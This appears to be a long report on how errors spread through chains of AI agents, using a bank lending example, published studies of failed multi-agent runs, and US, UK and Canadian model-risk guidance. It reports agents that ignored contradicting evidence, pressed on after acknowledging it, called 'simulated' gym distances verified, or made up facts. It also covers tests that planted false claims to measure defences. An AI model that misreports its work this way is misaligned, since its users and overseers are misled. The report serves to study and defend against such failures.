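The employee wanted to fix the error immediately, but Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told staff to keep quiet and leave it until the new Risk Model was ready, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). He did not ask anyone to estimate the damage. Meanwhile, a team in London was looking for the cause of the clients' complaints, and staff did not admit the error to that team until September.

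| Event | Date | Months since the error began |
|---|---|---|
| An employee finds the error | June 2009 | 26 |
| The firm fixes it for US portfolios | September 2009 | 29 |
| The firm finishes fixing it for other portfolios | Early November 2009 | 31 |
| The chief executive learns of it | Late November 2009 | 31 |
| Clients learn of it | April 2010 | 36 |

The repair was complete before the chief executive knew that anything had been wrong. Some members of the committee that approved it did not know that it corrected an error. The firm's rules required staff to tell senior management about any control failure that cost $25,000 or more. An outside consultant estimated that this one cost clients about $217 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios.

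The firm and Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm repaid the losses, and together they paid $27.5 million in penalties. The SEC (2012) called the cases its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The main legal offence was concealing the error, but the error affected portfolios for 31 months and nobody found it for the first 26. Earlier detection would therefore probably have saved clients more than prompt reporting, although the SEC's orders don't break down the loss by month.

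### Evidence that agents did not use

The record of a chain of AI agents often already contains the evidence needed to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examines 95 failed runs from two public collections. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, where teams of agents tried to answer questions, and seven came from MAD. The researchers left out a few very long runs and worked through the rest in batches until their budget ran out.

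A separate copy of the language model Claude read each run in full and completed a form with 38 fields. It had to identify the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure and cite a specific line for each step it named. No person repeated this work. The 88 Who&When runs have human labels, and in 59% of them Claude placed the earliest fault within one step of the labelled one. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the labels were made for a slightly different question.

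The wrong information was reused a median of five times between its origin and the visible symptom. Typically, one agent reached a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

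Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one, so the same problem returned in another form. The equivalent in the lending chain would be asking the income agent to try again while leaving $105,000 in the record.

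However, the sample contains only failed runs, so it makes agents look worse at repair than they are. If a response had fully removed an error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. Some of the 95 runs contain errors that the agents repaired before a different error caused the failure. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how repairs fail than for estimating how often they fail.

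It also suggests that restoring an agent from a saved copy of its state, a common way to recover from software faults, has limited value. Claude judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

### Tracing a failure back to one step

To repair a chain, investigators need to know where the error began. Researchers call identifying that point failure attribution, and the standard benchmark for it is Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs. For each run, people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

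In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. Another made the decisive error at step 16, when it overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of the rankings. The failure became visible at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the step that caused a failure is hard to find because a failed run often contains several steps that look wrong, including mistakes that agents later corrected and steps that only repeated an earlier mistake. Their method works backwards from the final answer along the dependency graph, then asks a language model which repair would have made the run succeed. It beat the previous best scores for finding the exact step by 3.45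 and 4.40 percentage points on the benchmark's two parts.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a dependency graph. The paper compares its method with seven others on all 184 runs, using three language models. The table shows some of the results with GLM-5.2, the model with which DeFA did best.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
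| Judge one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly halve the record | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe, which traces back from symptoms | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Even DeFA identified the wrong step in almost half of the runs. Its advantage nearly disappears in the last column, which allows a margin of three steps either way, so DeFA is less useful to an investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway. That margin is lenient because about two-thirds of the runs come from a group with a median length of ten steps, and it can cover most of a run that short.

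The labels are sometimes doubtful. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 runs from one of the benchmark's two systems had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels assign 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, so a method can score well by attributing a software fault to an agent.

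A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this doubt. Its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know where each error began (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time, and the simplest method, reading the whole record at once, found it 69.7%. The simplest method did much better here than on the older benchmark, which suggests that inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, as well as more reliably labelled.

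### Finding a weak agent

Attribution starts with a known failure, but a bank does not know which of today's loan decisions are wrong. IE-Prop, the risk estimator described earlier, can help it choose which decisions to review. Ganguly and colleagues train IE-Prop on past runs with known answers. For each exchange, a text encoder converts the task, the two agents' roles and their messages into numbers, and a small neural network learns how such exchanges relate to errors. The estimate can therefore reflect whether the receiver questioned the message or copied it.

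In 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop was better at ranking wrong answers than an estimator that used only the receiver's text. It could also detect new mistakes by a receiver whose sender had been right. On medical questions in a simple chain, it scored 0.88 at this with the largest model and 0.68 with the smallest, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The misread income would be hard for IE-Prop to detect. The income agent correctly divides the figure by twelve, and that exchange looks the same whether the figure is right or wrong. IE-Prop could flag the file only if the document agent's own output showed some sign of doubt.

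Yu and colleagues used REPA to find an agent that had stopped doing its job. They disabled one agent's role and scored how much every agent's work declined compared with a healthy run. Scores also fall for agents downstream of the fault, so REPA subtracts the part of each decline that upstream agents explain. Suppose the document agent's score falls by 0.4 and the downstream income agent's by 0.5, and earlier measurements show that the income agent's score usually falls 1.1 times as much as the document agent's. The income agent's expected decline is then 0.44, which leaves only 0.06 unexplained. The document agent is therefore the likelier source, although its score fell less.

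REPA found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at each agent's own change. Its false positive rate was 5%, compared with 23% for the other method. The researchers then restored the original instructions of the one agent each method identified. Restoring the agent REPA identified raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, almost the healthy system's 32%. The repair test used a single model, and even the healthy system was usually wrong.

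REPA can also identify which agent should receive extra reference material. Giving the material to that agent alone raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with giving none, and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that language models process. But REPA needs a normal run for comparison, and it suits a lasting fault, such as a damaged instruction, better than a one-time error, such as a dropped decimal point.

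### Which checks would catch the misread income

Ordinary checks can stop many errors without a model of how they spread. Suppose the bank is choosing among four checks and might face four mistakes. The document agent may read $10,500 as $105,000. It may read $16,000 as $16,100, which is enough to turn a refusal into an offer for the applicant near the threshold. The form may state the wrong income. Or the income agent may fail to divide by twelve.

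| Check | $105,000 for $10,500 | $16,100 for $16,000 | Wrong income on the form | No division by twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag annual incomes above $500,000 | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Compare annual income with the pay slip and flag gaps above 25% | Yes | No | If the gap is large | No |
| Read the form again | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Recalculate monthly income from the recorded annual income | No | No | No | Yes |

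The range check in the first row is the easiest to add, at a line or two of code. It catches missing fields and impossible values but misses errors that look plausible. At AXA Rosenberg, a risk of 0.05% would have looked low but possible. Attaching a unit to every figure would have been more useful, because software can then reject a decimal where it expects a percentage.

A reconciliation check compares two figures that should agree. Twelve times the $875 on the pay slip is $10,500, so an annual income of $105,000 stands out. The check requires a second figure from a separate source. It also requires a sensible tolerance, because bonuses, second jobs and changes of employer create legitimate differences between a pay slip and a year's income.

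Rereading the source document can catch smaller misreadings. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have reached the error in 74% of the failed runs, the highest share for any of the 11 kinds of control they considered. The estimate rests on Claude's judgement of the records, since the researchers did not rerun the agents with a reviewer. Such a review requires reading every document again and widening access to applicants' private papers. The second reader may also miss the same faint decimal point, particularly if it is the same model. Human inspectors miss about 40% of the errors in spreadsheets.

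Checks work better before a figure becomes prose, as Singh and Pawar's experiment showed. The credit model is a similar turning point in the lending chain. Anyone with the file can compare the $105,000 that goes into the model with the form, but no document states the 2% chance of default that comes out. An early check can't catch mistakes that later agents introduce, so the bank would still need one at the end.

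Independent recomputation is the best of these checks for finding a wrong formula. A comparison of two Risk Models exposed the fault at AXA Rosenberg, and a separate calculation would have exposed the wrong divisor in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. But to catch a misreading, the second calculation must start from the documents, because one that starts from $105,000 will also produce $8,750 a month. Recomputation also takes the most work, because someone has to maintain a second version and investigate every difference. Even then, both versions may miss the same error.

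A halt before an irreversible action keeps an error repairable while other checks run, though it detects nothing by itself. The lending chain needs two halts, one before the bank sends the offer and one before the limits agent uses the loan to raise the limit for other borrowers. Each halt must control the action directly, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million account limit, which had no connection to the order router. Halts cause delay, and the 95 failed runs provide little evidence on whether they are worth it, because in 92 of those runs the agents never changed anything in a shared or outside system.

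### Keeping a record of where claims came from

A useful provenance record for the applicant's income would contain the page of the form, the exact characters "10,500.0", the agent that read them, and every later value that used the result. A program could then compare the characters with $105,000 and find the dropped decimal point. The record would also help people trace the error from the income to the default estimate, the offer and the raised lending limit, and repair it. A record that named only the form might do harm by making $105,000 look well supported.

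Provenance is most useful against claims with no source. Wang and colleagues list it as the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control. In most of those runs, an agent made up facts that a rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked.

*From Spark to Fire* (March 2026) builds a working defence from such a record. A program between the agents splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims and their dependencies. It passes on claims that the record supports, and returns contradicted claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request for a rewrite. For claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, the fastest setting attaches a warning, the balanced setting verifies those from influential agents such as summarisers, and the strict setting verifies them all.

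The researchers planted false claims in three systems and counted how often the final output was free of them. They compared the results with those of agents that reviewed their own work before sending it. The second column gives the average for claims written in plain words, which are closer to ordinary mistakes. Other planted claims used persuasive wording, such as an appeal to company policy.

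| Defence | Free of the false claim, all wordings | Free of the false claim, plain wording | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 85% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim record, fastest setting | 89% | 97% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, balanced setting | 93% | 98% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, strict setting | 94% | 97% | 57,610 | 218 |

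The rise from 32% to 89% or more comes mostly from persuasive claims, which self-review almost never stopped. The improvement for plain claims is about 12 percentage points, because in most settings few of them reached the final output even without a defence. A bank worried mainly about honest misreadings should expect the smaller benefit. The strict setting used nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest one for a gain of five points.

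Blocking false claims mattered more than any other part of the defence. When the researchers let the program identify false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. Similarly, the employee who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error could identify it but not stop it.

The first time $105,000 appeared in the lending chain, the record would probably neither support nor contradict it. The fastest setting would forward it with a warning. The strict setting would look for evidence, but that would help only if the program could read the pay slip. If a careless check led the record to list $105,000 as confirmed, the program would treat a later message with the correct $10,500 as a contradiction and send it back.

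### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications, and the document agent seriously misreads the income in 100 of them. With a tolerance of 25%, the pay-slip check flags 90 of the misreadings and 1% of the correct incomes. With a tolerance of 10%, it flags 95 of the misreadings but 8% of the correct incomes. A person spends 20 minutes on each flagged file.

| Tolerance | Misreadings flagged | Correct incomes flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
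|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 63 hours |
| 10% | 95 | 792 | 11% | 296 hours |

The tighter check finds five more errors but takes 233 more hours of work, or about 47 hours per error. That is well worth the time if each error would have led to a $315,000 loan that the applicant could not repay, but not if most of the errors would barely have changed the loan. The tighter check also delays 693 more applicants whose papers were in order.

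The bank could reduce the delays by running the credit model and the terms agent twice, once with each income, and holding a file only if the results differ. Suppose an applicant with few debts asks for $20,000. The form gives an income of $60,000, while the pay slips suggest $66,000. Both figures lead to approval, so the loan can go ahead. The misread file would stay on hold, because $105,000 leads to an offer and $10,500 to a refusal.

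Letting software replace every flagged income with the pay-slip figure to save review time would be a mistake, because it would add more errors than it removed. Even if the pay slip were right for every flagged misreading, the looser check would correct 90 incomes and make 99 correct ones wrong. The tighter check would correct 95 and make 792 wrong.

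## What bank guidance on model risk asks for, from SR 11-7 to the 2026 documents

US banks have long had official guidance on checks like these for their statistical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model validation in 2000. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, which also covered how banks build, use and keep track of models. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 all three replaced it with the shorter SR 26-2, and in November the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI.

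### What SR 11-7 meant by a model and by model risk

The Federal Reserve and the OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be partly or wholly based on judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. The agencies left other methods outside the guidance but said in a footnote that banks should control them rigorously too.

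A model had three components. The input component delivered data and assumptions, the processing component turned them into estimates, and the reporting component presented the estimates in a form the business could use. In the lending chain's credit model, these are the figures for income and debts, the formula, and the line in the file that gives a 15% chance of default. Validators were supposed to examine all three, so a correct formula was not enough to make a model sound.

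SR 11-7 gave two main reasons for model risk. First, a model may contain errors, which can arise at any point from its design to its installation in the bank's computers. Wrong inputs and assumptions also count as errors, so this reason covers both the misread income and the wrong divisor in JPMorgan's spreadsheet.

Second, people may misuse a model that works as designed. Suppose the bank built its credit model from the records of salaried employees and now applies it to self-employed people, whose incomes vary more. The estimated chances of default may be too low even if every calculation is correct. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds misunderstanding a model's limitations to this category. A bank can also misuse a model unintentionally, because markets and customers change and the model does not.

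Because every model simplifies, the regulators suggested reporting a range of outputs where a single figure would look too precise. They were more doubtful about deliberately cautious estimates, because caution may not make up for a wrong model. For example, if a portfolio's gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, raising the confidence level of its VaR from 95% to 99% increases the figure by about 41%. If the formula mistakenly halves volatility, the 99% figure would still be about 29% below the correct 95% figure.

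### Who should question a model

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. These people need incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are stronger when they are separate from the developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means enough technical skill to follow the method, and influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error was competent but lacked the influence to get it fixed.

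The regulators valued questions from a model's users but did not rely on them. Users tend to focus on what affects their own results and are less likely to challenge an output that benefits them. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, for instance, had little reason to question a VaR model that gave it more room to trade.

### The three elements of validation

Banks were supposed to validate a model before first using it and to keep validating it for as long as they used it. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had no part in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict. Developers and users could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or use it only under very tight constraints. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year.

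The first element, conceptual soundness, concerns whether the model's design makes sense. Validators read the documentation, compare the method with alternatives and check that the data used to build the model represent the bank's own customers. Where appropriate, they also run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change by a reasonable amount. Changing several inputs at once can expose interactions that separate tests would miss, and testing extreme values shows where the model becomes unreliable.

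Ongoing monitoring checks that a model still works in daily use. It includes process verification, which checks that the inputs are accurate and complete and that the software works as its designers intended. It also includes benchmarking, which compares the model's inputs and outputs with those from other data or models. SR 11-7 warned that a close match can falsely reassure a bank. Language models with shared blind spots, for example, can produce matching results that are wrong.

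Monitoring also includes overrides, the cases where staff ignore or change a model's output. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

The third element, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what happened. One form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For example, losses should exceed a one-day VaR at 95% confidence on about 12 of 250 trading days. If a formula wrongly halves the estimate and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed it on about 51 days. Over 20 days, the expected numbers are only about one with the correct estimate and four with the halved one, so back-testing may take a while to give a clear answer. Banks were also expected to check whether losses above VaR came in clusters, which a yearly count would not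 show.

Loans can take years to default. For models with such long horizons, SR 11-7 recommended additional "early warning" measures soon after the model was introduced. It also called for banks that adjusted a model to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one. This test is close to the parallel run that Demos said JPMorgan should have carried out.

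### Inventories, code changes and outside suppliers

Under SR 11-7, banks were to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. The suggested entry for each model covered its purpose, restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of its validations. It also covered the type and source of its inputs, any other models among its components, and the intended use of its outputs. A bank that recorded these last three items for every model would have most of the information needed to draw a dependency graph, although SR 11-7 does not mention one.

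The bank was also to let only approved people change a model's code, and to log every change so that it could be audited. Material changes required validation. The regulators called for special attention to the connections between systems, since a model often draws on several sources of data and feeds several databases and reports. The conversion missing at AXA Rosenberg belonged in this kind of connecting code.

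The same principles applied to models bought from outside suppliers, with some allowance for trade secrets. A supplier was to explain the model's design, provide test results and disclose where its use might cause problems. A bank that could not see the code could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and was to compare the model's results with its own experience. If the supplier also provided data or assumptions, the bank was to check whether they suited its situation. The volatility figure that S&P accepted from ABN Amro is the sort of assumption the regulators had in mind, although the guidance did not apply to S&P because it was a rating agency.

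Senior managers were to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, and control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal auditors were to check that all this was happening, without repeating the validators' work.

### Three passages that deal with chains

Most of SR 11-7 concerns one model at a time. The main exception is a passage on aggregate model risk, which told banks to consider the risk from their models together as well as individually. Aggregate risk can come from interactions and dependencies among models, reliance on common assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could affect several models at once. The passage therefore covers both errors from a shared source and errors that one model passes to the next. SR 11-7 gives no formula for adding up these risks, and little guidance on assessing them beyond keeping a firm-wide inventory.

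The section on testing has a single sentence on downstream effects, which says developers should also evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use those results as inputs. Suppose a bank's forecast of interest rates is usually within half a percentage point, which seems accurate enough. If a half-point error changes the forecast of house prices by 4%, and that changes the estimate of loan losses by 20%, the interest-rate forecast may be too inaccurate for estimating loan losses. Testing the interest-rate model alone would not reveal this. Read literally, the sentence covers only models that use the results directly, so the developers of the interest-rate forecast would test its effect on the house-price forecast but might not test its effect on the loan-loss estimate.

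The remaining passage warns that spreadsheets and other applications built by their users are "particularly prone to model risk". It appears in the part on process verification, next to the advice on code changes and system connections. The audits described earlier support the warning, as does the VaR spreadsheet that JPMorgan adopted less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared.

### What changed in April 2026

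The three agencies issued SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what they withdrew along with SR 11-7, including a 2021 statement on models used to comply with anti-money-laundering law and a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, describes this as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

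SR 26-2 keeps many of SR 11-7's ideas. It still recommends effective challenge, and its validation section still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. It differs most in which banks and methods it covers, how much detail it gives, and what happens to a bank that does not follow it.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the issuing agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
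| Simple spreadsheet arithmetic | No exclusion, and a warning about spreadsheets | Excluded, and no warning |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |
| Aggregate model risk | Banks "should consider" it | Assessing it is "sound practice" |
| Effect on models that use the results | Banks should evaluate it | No mention |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
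| Sensitivity analysis | Recommended where appropriate | No mention |
| Control of code changes | Approved people only, with a log | No mention |
| Inventory | Firm-wide, with a list of suggested contents | "Common industry practice", with contents left to the bank |

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has many complex models or unusual activities. The OCC (2026) told community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to the limitations in the text.

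SR 26-2 also states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A footnote says the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than a regulation, but it told all banks to make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations".

The definition of model risk is also slightly narrower. SR 11-7 referred to "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, while SR 26-2 refers to adverse financial consequences. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that it would remove reputational risk from its examinations.

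SR 26-2's exclusion of simple arithmetic depends on the calculation, not the software. Reinhart and Rogoff's averages would be outside SR 26-2 even if a bank had calculated them. A VaR model applies statistical theory, so it would count as a model even in a spreadsheet like JPMorgan's. SR 26-2 also excludes simple rule-based software, so a program that only divided annual income by twelve would not be a model, even though an error in it would distort the credit model's output.

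For models that remain within the guidance, the amount of scrutiny depends on materiality. SR 26-2 bases materiality on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank might measure exposure by the size of the portfolio that a model affects. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than identify it and watch for changes that would make it material.

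The guidance on validation has also become more flexible. Both texts allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls and a warning to the people who rely on it. In 2011 the regulators gave a shortage of data as an example of when this might be necessary. The 2026 text gives a broader example, "an urgent business need", which JPMorgan's traders could have cited in January 2012.

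The new text keeps only one of the three passages on chains, the one on aggregate risk, with its list of causes almost unchanged. It omits the warning about spreadsheets and the sentence about testing a model's effect on other models, so developers no longer have an instruction to check those effects when they test a model. The omission doesn't mean the agencies want banks to stop checking. A bank that takes aggregate risk seriously will probably still check, since dependencies among models are the first item on the list.

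A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so a machine-learning system that produces credit scores can count as a model if it neither generates content nor acts as an agent. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for everything outside the guidance through their usual risk management. On the day the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) said they would soon publish a joint request for information on banks' use of AI.

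### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC alone issued a framework for its examiners in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order from that autumn, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The OCC's term covers the ordinary systems that banks already use, whereas in AI research "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of SI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

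The framework covers AI in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other normal business activities. It is designed to work alongside SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as its own Bulletin 2026-13. The bulletin's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and a footnote says the new framework is therefore more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

The OCC framework has even weaker legal status than SR 26-2 because it is not addressed to banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it sets no expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still read it closely to see what examiners may ask about. The OCC plans to update it regularly.

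The central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. A bank may classify a system more by those consequences, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

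The OCC groups sixteen components, such as data governance and testing, into six pillars. The table's last column gives invented examples for the terms agent in the lending chain.

| Pillar | Subject | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may offer loans but not edit an applicant's record |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | The size of a mistaken loan, and whether the bank can withdraw the offer |
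| Control | How the bank prevents improper actions | A person approves every offer above $50,000 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | A named executive receives a weekly report on unusual offers |
| Resilience | How the bank contains and repairs a failure while business continues | Staff can suspend the agent and process applications by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testers enter false incomes and check whether the offers stop |

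The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the components in more detail, and nearly every recommendation in it uses "may" or "could". On model risk, some established principles for developing, validating and monitoring models "may be instructive". A bank may need to adapt how often and how independently it checks a system if the system changes quickly, gives different answers to the same input, or relies on a supplier that updates it continuously.

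The framework distinguishes between two arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and a practical way to intervene. A bank may choose between them based on an action's possible consequences, how easily the bank could reverse it, and how many decisions the system makes, since a person can't easily approve ten thousand loans a day.

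Several components bear on errors that move between systems. When a bank classifies a use of AI, it could consider the system's interdependencies with other systems, the reversibility of its actions, its financial impact and the range of its permissions. Data governance may cover lineage (provenance) and may extend to data the system creates, such as logs and outputs like the income agent's monthly figure. Monitoring may track average performance and also look for rare events that could cause serious harm. For more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and recover. These plans may also cover outside agents that contact the bank through its ordinary channels, such as a customer's own AI assistant.

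Tests may also need to be broader, stricter, more frequent and more independent when a model's use is more material.

The framework is more cautious than SR 26-2 about aggregate risk. The OCC says identifying "transmission channels" may help, because AI can affect several kinds of risk at once, but adds that this does not imply a requirement to aggregate SI risk. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk either. If the terms agent makes bad loans, for example, the bank would manage the resulting risk as part of its credit risk.

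### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, published its own model risk principles in May 2023 as Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect on May 17, 2024. SS1/23 applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It does not exclude AI, and its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, whereas both US texts require quantitative estimates. *Governing the Invisible*, by Mitratech, which sells compliance software, reports that SS1/23 explicitly covers spreadsheet calculations, in contrast to SR 26-2. It also calls the principles binding, which slightly overstates their status, because a supervisory statement sets out the regulator's expectations and is not itself a rule.

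Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

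## How well SR 11-7 works as a template for chains of agents

SR 11-7 no longer applies to any bank, but a bank can still use it as a template. Many banks already have suitable staff and procedures. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, banks have so far managed AI largely through model risk management and their controls on outside suppliers. Most of the 2011 guidance would be useful for the lending chain, but nearly every part needs some change.

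### Ten elements of the guidance

| Element | What the bank would do | What this could catch | What must change for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide which components need controls | Errors from components that aren't models | Include every component whose output feeds another component or a decision |
| Inventory | Record each component's inputs and the users of its output | Shared sources, and the routes an error could take | Add tools, permissions and versions, and update the record automatically |
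| Validation of inputs | Compare the recorded income with the form and pay slip | A misreading, before later agents transform it | Check every file at the handoff |
| Sensitivity analysis | Change the income and see what happens | Amplification and thresholds | Test the whole chain, and repeat each run |
| Benchmarking | Get a second reading of the form | A single-point error | Use separate evidence, and count the errors that both readers miss |
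| Outcomes analysis | Compare estimated defaults with actual ones | Lasting errors that affect many loans | Also check a sample of each agent's outputs against known answers |
| Effective challenge | Have independent people question the chain | Errors that agents accept from one another | Give reviewers the power to stop an offer |
| Change control | Approve, log and test changes | New errors from an altered component | Cover instructions, tools and language models as well as code |
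| Vendor models | Test a supplier's model on the bank's own documents | Weaknesses common to several agents | Retest when the supplier updates the model |
| Aggregate risk | Examine the components together | Shared-source errors and feedback | Plant errors and follow them to the decision |

### Which components to include, and how to check their inputs

The credit model clearly fits the 2011 definition of a model. The document agent is a harder case. It runs on a statistical language model and produces a number, but it copies that number from the form, which is hardly estimation. An agent that drafted refusal letters would be outside the definition because its output is text. A bank that applied the definition strictly might examine the credit model, which worked correctly, and ignore the agent that misread the form.

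In the SR 11-7 footnote on more qualitative methods, the Federal Reserve and the OCC partly close this gap by asking for rigorous controls on those methods too, but they don't describe the controls. A more practical rule is to include every component whose output feeds another component or a decision. This rule covers the income agent, even though dividing by twelve is simple arithmetic.

The regulators wanted a separate inventory entry for any variation of a model that needs its own validation. If the document agent has three sets of instructions for different kinds of applicants and can run on either of two language models, the bank may need six entries. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that a register that people update from time to time can't keep up with agents at all, because an agent chooses its tools and may call other agents while it works. The bank can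 partly address this by recording what each agent is allowed to use and logging what it uses in each run.

Input validation is the element most likely to catch the misread income, but only if the bank checks every file. Suppose the document agent misreads 1% of forms and the bank checks a random sample of 200 forms each month. The bank will find about two misreadings in an average month, and in any given month it has a 13% chance (0.99<sup>200</sup>) of finding none. The sample helps estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but it can't catch misread forms outside the sample, so the bank also needs the pay-slip comparison on each application.

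### Testing the chain when the right answer is unknown

A $100 error in income barely changes the credit model's estimated chance of default, but for the applicant close to the 10% threshold it turns a refusal into an offer. Sensitivity analysis of the credit model alone would miss this, so the bank should trace the error through to the terms agent's decision. It should also test large errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, because their effects can't be predicted from those of small errors.

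Agents can give different answers to the same input, a complication that SR 11-7 did not have to deal with. Suppose an agent makes the right decision in four runs out of five. If the bank runs it once with the original file and once with a harmless change, the two decisions will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) by chance alone. The bank therefore has to run each version several times and compare the error rates.

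Outcomes analysis has a more serious problem because back-testing requires known outcomes, and loans can take years to default. Some outcomes never become known. If the document agent reads $105,000 as $10,500, the bank refuses a good applicant and never learns whether that person would have repaid, so its loan records reveal only errors that led to loans.

Even those errors can be hard to detect. Suppose the bank grants 5,000 loans and expects 5% of them, or 250, to default. In 100 of the files, a misread income makes a 15% chance of default look like 2%. These misreadings add about 13 defaults, less than the typical random variation of about 15 in the total.

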